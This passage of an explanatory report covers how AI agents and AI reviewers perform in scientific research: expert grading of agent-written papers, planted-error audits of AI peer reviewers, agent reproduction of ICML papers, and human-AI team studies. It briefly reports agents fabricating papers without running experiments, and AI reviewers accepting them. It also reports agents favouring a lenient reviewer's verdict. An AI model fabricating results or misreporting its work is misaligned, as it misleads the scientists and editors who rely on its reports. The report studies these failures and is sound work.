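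Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They were also co-authors of the evaluation, and some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found no answer. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews so that other experts could judge them, and plan further runs with newer models.

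A journal could not use this method for every submission, because each review takes days of an expert's time. But the method does suggest inviting a reviewer who has worked on the same question when an important paper comes from an agent. That person is the most likely to recognize an unjustified leap, though the editor has to watch for a rival's bias.

### How many planted errors AI reviewers catch

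AI reviewers are cheap enough to use on every paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy, so he made some errors by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

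All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the plan before collecting data) and about reporting every measure. No system flagged the possibility that the researchers had left measures out, though a careful human reviewer might have.

Litvak did not measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and only about seven of those would have concerned planted errors. The rest may include both real faults in the original papers and false positives. He also used a language model to match comments to errors and checked only some of the results himself.

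In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. To measure false positives, they also gave each of the 12 reviewing systems clean copies. The table gives the share of the astrophysics errors that five of the systems caught.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
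|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code, running Opus 4.7 | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 57.8% | 45.2% | 35.6% | 37.3% |

Skepthical is the team's own system, and the other four rows show results with a long, detailed prompt. With a one-sentence prompt, Gemini's total was only 11.9 per cent. So a journal that says it "used AI to check the paper" reveals very little unless it names the model and the prompt.

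Tools helped where a model could not find the answer by reading alone. Claude Code used the same model and instructions as Claude Opus 4.7 but could run programs, and it caught more of the numerical and mathematical errors. Skepthical did best on citations because it always retrieves and reads the cited papers. It did not have this advantage in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better.

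False-positive rates were below 10 per cent for most systems, and mathematics was the main source of false alarms. This is encouraging, but language models and software made most of the decisions about which alarms were false, and the errors were planted. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* used 91 real errors from 83 published papers, each error serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best models tested in 2025 found only about a fifth of them. Newer models would probably do better, but the editor should not expect the 70 per cent that Skepthical achieved.

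### What scientists think of AI criticism

A reviewer's comment can be correct but not worth an author's time. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had backed it with enough evidence.

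GPT-5.2 had a combined score of 60.0 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human did, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were about issues that no human had mentioned.

The comparison favours the AI reviewers somewhat, because the researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper. The human reviews contained almost nine on average, and anyone who has to choose five will probably drop the weakest. The limit is still a good idea for a journal. The scientists spent 469 hours on their ratings, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that rate, a reviewer would need about eight hours to assess the 51 comments that GPT-5.5 made on each of Litvak's papers.

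Kim and colleagues also found 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that the human reviewers did not share. The AI reviewers often lacked knowledge of a small field's conventions, lost track of material spread across long papers and supplements, and exaggerated minor problems. An editor could correct for the exaggeration but may not know the field well enough to notice when a review overlooks its conventions.

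### Why a second AI may miss the same error

Criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for pairs of human reviewers. The AI models came from three companies, but models from different companies can pick up the same routines. An AI reviewer may therefore accept the missing blanks for the same reason the microbiologist's assistant deleted them. Two human reviewers are more likely to have learned different habits, perhaps because one works with bacteria and the other with statistics.

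This is compatible with Litvak's finding that pooling raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, though the two seem to conflict. With an overlap of 21 per cent, one model can still catch errors that another missed. The gain came from using different systems. Litvak found no additional errors when he ran the same model three times.

His figures also show that pooling has a limit. If the 11 systems missed errors independently and all the errors were equally hard to find, GPT-5.5 would miss any given error 29 per cent of the time, Reviewer3 would miss it 70 per cent of the time, and so on. The product of all 11 rates is about 0.00015, so the chance that even one of the 100 errors would escape every system is about 1.5 per cent. In fact, seven escaped them all, so the systems must have tended to miss the same omissions, and adding a twelfth system of the same kind would probably not have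 helped much.

An editor who uses AI reviewers should choose two models from different companies and avoid the model used for the research, if the authors have disclosed it. If neither reviewer finds a problem, that is weaker evidence that the paper is sound than clean reports from two independent reviewers would be.

### Using agents to reproduce published papers

An agent can also test a paper by running its code or repeating its experiments. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and the preprint platform alphaXiv invited volunteers to use coding agents to reproduce the claims of ICML 2026 papers. The event ran from 15 July to 2 August, according to ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 people took part and published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers.

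The company SAI Labs had agents examine the 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at the conference. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that 92 of these had at least five testable claims. *ReproBridge* (2026) describes another attempt, on papers selected because their code was available and usable.

| Attempt | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face volunteers | 2,226 accepted papers | At least one claim verified in 51%; all reproduced in 266 papers (12%) |
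| SAI Labs | 92 oral papers with at least five testable claims | More than 80% of claims reproduced in eight papers (9%) |
| *ReproBridge* | 36 highlighted papers with usable code | 70.3% of 1,463 results matched |

The results differ so much partly because the projects counted different things. *ReproBridge* began with 742 papers, of which only 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. The researchers then dropped 14 papers from a random sample of 50 because files were missing, the experiments needed too much computing or the work depended on models they could not access. *ReproBridge*'s 70.3 per cent is a reasonable estimate for papers that outsiders can run, but it is weak evidence about the rest.

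A failed reproduction may also be the agent's fault. The volunteers' agents found at least one false or disputed claim in 23 per cent of the papers, but independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. Many tests were small. Ighomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, labels one attempt "toy-scale" because it used five items instead of the paper's full benchmark. It got four of the five right, or 80 per cent, and one more mistake would have lowered the score to 60 per cent.

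A clearer example comes from astronomy, where researchers had agents reproduce 14 published studies. The Russian technology site ixbt.com described the results in October 2026. In one study, 12 reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave distances from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). Only one matched the published value of about 2.70. That match depended on a small correction stated in the paper, but the agents did not recognize its importance until they had compared the results. An editor should treat a mismatch like this as a question for the authors. She should also be cautious about a match, because an agent that tries 12 methods may reach the published number by luck.

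In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published machine-learning papers, looking only for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas or tables that contradict the text. The average number of mistakes it found per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Most mistakes were minor, but 30.8 per cent of the NeurIPS papers had at least one that might affect how readers interpret or use the results.

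The team examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 per cent. The checker also found 60.0 per cent of 90 errors that the team had planted in its own papers. If both rates apply to every year, the true averages would be about 5.3 and 8.2 mistakes per paper (for 2025, 5.9 × 0.832 / 0.60). The increase remained when the team checked only the first ten pages, so longer appendices cannot explain all of it. The study does not show that AI-assisted writing caused the increase, some of which could come from the checker working better on recent papers.

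### Who should check what

Ordinary software should check a paper first. It can confirm that every reference exists, that the authors have supplied their data, code and any agent log, and that the code runs. These checks take little effort, and someone can usually resolve a false alarm in minutes. Software can also make omissions easier to see. If the submission form asks how many analyses the authors ran and whether they reported every measure, reviewers can spot an empty box instead of having to notice that the paper leaves something out.

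AI reviewers are best at comparing parts of a submission that a person has no time to read in full, such as the methods section and the code. An AI reviewer should report at most five problems and quote the line or passage that supports each one. Authors can use the same tools to fix errors before they submit, which saves reviewers time. Qazinform reports that in a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to ICML 2026, 35 per cent said Google's Paper Assistant Tool had found errors in their manuscripts.

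AI reviewers should not recommend acceptance or rejection. In tests that Liu and colleagues cite, AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of papers that agents had fabricated without running any experiments. The reviewers' recommendations can also mislead those who receive them. In the shadow evaluations, one AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave this recommendation more weight than the stricter reviews.

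Human reviewers should decide which AI criticisms are right, whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and whether the question was worth asking. They should also look for what is missing, since the AI systems did worst at that. For the microbiologist's paper, software could count the missing strains, an AI reviewer could find the line of code that deletes them, and a reviewer who has grown bacteria would know why the readings were blank.

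The editor should still invite at least two people with different expertise, because human reviewers rarely raise the same points. If two AI reviewers supply ten criticisms in total, each human reviewer will need about an hour and a half to assess them. A reviewer with four hours available would then have two and a half left for the paper. If that is too little, the editor should shorten the list of AI criticisms.

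## Keeping researchers able to judge AI output

A reviewer who has grown bacteria knows why the microbiologist's readings were blank. She learned this at the bench, probably by making mistakes that a colleague corrected. Every check described so far depends on someone who can spot such errors, and fewer younger scientists may be able to do so in ten years if they hand bench work to AI systems from the start.

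### Four roles and three illusions

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and M. J. Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, fear that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they reviewed recent proposals for AI in science and found that scientists imagine it in four roles. The last column of the table applies each role to the microbiologist's study.

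| Role | What scientists hope it will do | What it might do for the microbiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Read and summarize the literature, and suggest hypotheses | Summarize 40 papers on her mutation |
| Surrogate | Supply data that are hard or expensive to collect, including simulated human participants | Generate growth readings for doses she never tested |
| Quant | Analyse data too large or complex for people | Compare her two groups of strains |
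| Arbiter | Review papers and predict which findings will replicate | Review her manuscript |

In each role, the tool is meant to overcome a human weakness, such as limited time or personal bias. Messeri and Crockett argue that this encourages scientists to trust the tool as they would an expert colleague. People who rely on experts easily mistake the experts' understanding for their own, and the same can happen with AI. Messeri and Crockett describe three such illusions of understanding.

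The *illusion of explanatory depth* is the tendency to think you can explain something better than you can. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it more highly, although nobody had explained it to them. In another, students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew. A scientist might make this mistake with an accurate predictive model. If a model correctly predicts which of the microbiologist's strains will survive, she may feel that she knows why, even though the prediction doesn't explain it.

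The *illusion of exploratory breadth* affects what scientists choose to study. They believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those their tools can test. Similarly, when social scientists moved their studies online, questionnaires became more common relative to observations of behaviour because questionnaires are easy to run on a website. The microbiologist can get a predicted protein shape in minutes, so she might test one explanation after another that involves the drug pocket and never ask whether the resistant bacteria are pumping the drug out.

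Scientists under the *illusion of objectivity* believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's. Suppose a psychologist replaces 1,000 human participants with a language model that answers as if it were each of them. If some groups write little online, the model has little of their writing to imitate, but it will still answer fluently for them. The psychologist may think she has a representative sample, even though the answers for those groups are based mostly on what other people wrote.

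Experiments support the first of these three illusions, though many tested students or members of the public rather than scientists at work. The other two are mainly predictions about what will happen to a field if AI-assisted research dominates it. Messeri and Crockett add that more accurate tools would not remove the problem and might make it worse, because people would trust them more.

### Relying on tools that users do not fully understand

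One reply is that scientists have always used tools they could not fully explain. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) gives the example of computer simulations. Two decades ago, some astronomers thought real understanding required solving the equations by hand, so they dismissed colleagues who relied on simulations. Astronomers now accept simulations as a normal tool, but still test them against observations.

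Ting and his co-authors, an astronomer and two philosophers, think AI could follow the same path. They favour *pragmatic understanding*, the skill to use knowledge, tools and standards to reach scientific aims reliably. This kind of understanding comes in degrees and does not require knowing everything that happens inside a tool. By this measure, the microbiologist could understand AlphaFold well enough if she knew which of its predictions to trust and how to test the rest.

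This is a good argument against giving up opaque tools, but Messeri and Crockett don't propose that. It is less reassuring about skill, because people need experience to know when a tool is likely to be wrong. Astronomers who learned to judge simulations could compare them with observations and with equations they had solved themselves, while a student who has only seen a model's output has less to compare it with.

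Ting and colleagues raise a related worry about leaving well-defined problems to AI so that scientists can concentrate on finding problems worth solving, which AI does less well. Scientists may learn to find good problems partly by solving problems themselves, so they could lose the expertise that this division of labour was meant to give them more time to use.

### Finding errors with and without ChatGPT

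The strongest evidence on whether AI help affects people's ability to find errors comes from the AI Replication Games, seven one-day events held in 2024 (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*). The organizers randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results of a published social science study from the original data and code, look for coding errors, and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result holds up.

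The human-only teams could not use AI, and the AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT freely. The AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and could not read the article, data or code themselves. An error counted as major if it could affect the study's claims, for example if the code defined an important variable wrongly.

| Result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
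| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams with ChatGPT reproduced results about as often as teams without it, but found fewer than half as many major errors. Chance could easily explain the difference in minor errors, but it is unlikely to explain the difference in major errors (p = 0.006). An editor who looked only at reproduction rates would have concluded that the tool did no harm.

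The experiment does not establish that overreliance on ChatGPT was the cause. If relying on it had made people careless, the teams that used it most should have found the fewest errors. Instead, the AI-assisted teams that sent more prompts found slightly more errors, although the groups were small and this difference could be chance. Writing prompts and fixing ChatGPT's mistakes may have left teams less time to read the code.

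The models are also out of date, since the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a newer comparison, in which five researchers made 50 attempts to replicate 20 papers, some by hand and some with a coding agent running GPT-5.4. It was designed to study how people and agents work together, not whether their final answers were right, so it doesn't show whether the gap in major errors remains. The small trial of audit agents described earlier suggested that a tool built for auditing may well have the opposite effect.

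### Whether a team beats its better member

Experimenters have measured how well people and AI systems perform together in many kinds of work, as they do when a scientist checks AI output. They compare the team's results with those of the person alone and those of the AI alone. Suppose a person gets 60 per cent of cases right, an AI system gets 80 per cent, and the two together get 72 per cent. The AI has helped the person, but the team would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

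In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 such comparisons, mostly from before generative AI, and found this pattern on average (summarized in *Confirmation bias*, 2025). Working together hurt performance when the task was to make a decision and helped when it was to create something. Teams did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was the better of the two, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The researchers found no overall effect when they looked at only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

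The same three researchers have now repeated the exercise for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
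| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that a typical person with AI would outscore about 70 per cent of people without it. The negative figures mean that, on average, a person and an AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone. The negative figure for 2026 rests on only 171 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

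People gained most from AI on tasks the AI did better than they did. Teams also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. Similarly, some AI-assisted participants in the replication games later said that they gave ChatGPT small tasks, such as finding files, and kept the main reasoning for themselves. But these conditions weren't randomly assigned across the studies, so they may not have caused the better results.

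Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, so their study needs the same scrutiny as any other AI-assisted work. They themselves checked samples of 30 papers at the main stages and had a second AI model check more. They describe their audits as a sanity check and call for larger independent ones.

Accepting or rejecting an AI's answer is a decision, the kind of task on which earlier teams did badly. Scientists still have reason to keep judging the answers of an AI that is better than they are. The experiments could establish whether the person or the AI was better only because the researchers had a way to score the answers. The microbiologist does not know the right answer in advance, and if she never judges the AI's answers herself, she will have no way of noticing when it stops being better than she is.

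### What happens to skill over time

Most of these experiments last a few hours, so they measure how people perform with a tool rather than what they learn from it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) report in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that the typical study in the 2024 analysis had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies included a condition in which participants found out which answers were right.

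Berger and colleagues then compared the studies according to whether participants received this feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the team did worse than its better member working alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the team tended to do better (g = 0.30). The second estimate comes from only 24 results, its margin of error includes zero, and no study assigned feedback at random, so the finding is promising but tentative.

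If Berger and colleagues are right, people can learn when to trust an AI, but only if they find out when it was wrong. Scientists often find out late or never. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within days, while a microbiologist might wait a year for another laboratory to repeat her experiment. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help much less when it is slow or unreliable.

None of this shows whether researchers lose a skill they already have. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates do not cover learning or skill retention. The replication games compared teams on a single day, so the lower count of major errors found there is not evidence of lasting damage. A study could test researchers on spotting errors without AI, let half of them use AI for a year, and then test everyone again without it.

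### What scientists say about checking

Surveys are a weaker guide because they record what people say about themselves. In the surveys by OpenAI and Google described earlier, many scientists complained about the time they spend verifying AI output. That suggests they do check, but it doesn't show how often they check a particular kind of result or whether the check would have caught a mistake. Scientists also know they are supposed to check, so they have a reason to overstate how much they do.

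In discussions after the replication games, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the recorded times showed no significant difference between their teams and the human-only ones in how long they took to reproduce a result. A survey would therefore have recorded a benefit that the measurements did not show. Only 11 AI-assisted participants took part in the discussions, however, and ChatGPT may have saved them time on smaller jobs.

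Behaviour is better evidence of how well people check AI output. In the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, for instance, people seldom opened the sources that came with an answer. A laboratory could test its members, if they all agree in advance, by planting errors in AI output and seeing how many they catch.

### Whether AI narrows the range of topics

Messeri and Crockett's second illusion would matter most if AI were leading whole fields towards the same questions. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for this in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. They identified 310,957 papers that used AI with the help of a language model. They then used other software to place papers in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, and measured how wide an area different batches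 covered.

Papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than other papers, and the pattern held in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. They concentrated on topics with plentiful data. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Each scientist therefore has a reason to use AI, even if the field would benefit from more variety.

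Hao and colleagues describe AI as shrinking the range of topics that science studies, but their comparison shows only that AI papers are concentrated on fewer topics than other papers. Suppose 1,000 ordinary papers cover 100 topics, and scientists then publish 50 AI papers on 20 of those topics. The AI papers are more concentrated, but the field still covers 100 topics. It narrows only if the AI papers draw people away from the other 80. AI papers made up just 0.75 per cent of the total, and most of the study period came before chatbots.

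Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, reach a similar result with a larger collection of 227 million works published from 1960 to 2024. Research that used AI as a method was concentrated in fewer topics. In most fields it was also more likely to be retracted, which could mean that the work was weaker or people examined it more closely. The study has the same limit as the first, because scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who do may already work on popular topics.

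A third study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), examined whether whole fields had changed. It compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers in a collection of 2.5 million published from 2015 to 2025. If a field were narrowing, two papers chosen at random would share more and more terms.

- In physics and mathematics, the overlap stayed almost flat.
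- In computer science, papers became more alike, but the trend began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021.
- In the health and life sciences, papers seemed to become more alike after 2022. Much of this came from standard passages about matters such as licences and author contributions, and the trend became much flatter when the team removed 105 common phrases of this kind.

This is good evidence against a sudden narrowing, but Bekkerman and colleagues did not compare papers that used AI with papers that did not, so a change confined to a small share of papers could disappear in the average. Many of the studies published by 2025 also began before their authors had a capable chatbot.

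*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) links the spread of AI to scientists exploring more fields. However, the scientists who used AI most heavily in their writing were already more exploratory before the tools arrived, so the tools may not be the cause.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports a more convincing comparison by Hill and Stein, who studied research after the release of AlphaFold 2. Basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, relative to proteins whose structure scientists had already measured. The release gave scientists much more new information about the first group, so the change is easier to attribute to the tool. For these proteins, AI seems to have led researchers to questions they had neglected. The effect on variety probably depends on whether a tool supplies missing data or only works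 well where data are already plentiful.

### Practices that keep judgement in use

A researcher can write down her own answer before opening the AI's, even if it is only a rough estimate or a list of a paper's three weakest points. Suppose she would catch 60 per cent of serious errors on her own and an AI reviewer would catch 70 per cent. If they miss errors independently, only 12 per cent will escape both (0.4 × 0.3). If she reads the AI's list first and looks no further, she will miss 30 per cent. In practice, their misses overlap more than chance would predict, so the benefit will be smaller.

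The support for writing down one's own view before seeing the AI's is indirect. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements is a well-documented way to do better than either alone. But that research does not show that a busy scientist who writes her view down first will stick to it when the AI disagrees. If she also adds the right answer to her record whenever it becomes known, she gets the feedback that seemed to help in Berger's analysis, and after 50 cases she may see which kinds of question the AI gets wrong.

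**Researchers should work through a sample by hand.** If the microbiologist picked ten of her 240 strains at random and worked through the readings herself, she would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 72 blanks. She would then have to decide what a blank means. A small random sample will usually miss rare problems, as with fabricated references, so she should also deliberately include extreme and missing values.

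*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a team that spent about 45 hours replicating a 1996 study by hand. An AI system replicated it about as accurately. While writing the code, the team noticed that the original paper did not fully specify how to build its racism scale or identify Hispanic respondents. They also realized that they might be tempted to adjust these choices until their numbers matched, and matching numbers could have hidden the gaps. This was one paper, and 45 hours is far too long for routine use, but researchers could raise the same questions in much less time by doing a sample of the work by hand.

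Messeri and Crockett consider AI less risky when a researcher uses it to save time on something she could do herself, such as writing code. That is a reason to teach students the skill before they use the tool. Opportunities to learn such skills may also be shrinking. In Hao's data, papers that used AI had about two junior scientists on average, compared with nearly three on other papers, though AI may not be the reason.

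Students also need practice with the tools. In the replication games, AI-assisted teams with more AI experience seemed to find errors faster, but there were too few teams to be sure. None of the experiments described here trained one group by hand and another with AI and compared how well they caught errors, so the advice to start without the tool rests on judgement. A supervisor could have a student analyse one dataset by hand, then give her an AI analysis of another dataset with an error planted in the analysis, and tell her afterwards whether she found it.

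**Fields should keep independent methods in use.** If every laboratory studies a protein with the same predictor, they may all make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. Messeri and Crockett recommend teams whose members have different training and backgrounds, and cite evidence that interdisciplinary teams produce more valid AI research in biology and medicine. AI reviewers raise the same criticisms much more often than human reviewers do, which is another reason to keep people with different expertise involved.

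No experiment described here shows how much of a field's money should go to slower methods, so funders have to use their judgement. They have one strong practical reason to keep funding some of these methods. The CASP competition can measure how well AlphaFold performs only because some laboratories still determine protein structures by experiment. If those laboratories stopped, biologists would have no new experimental structures to test the next predictor against, and fewer people would know how to determine them.
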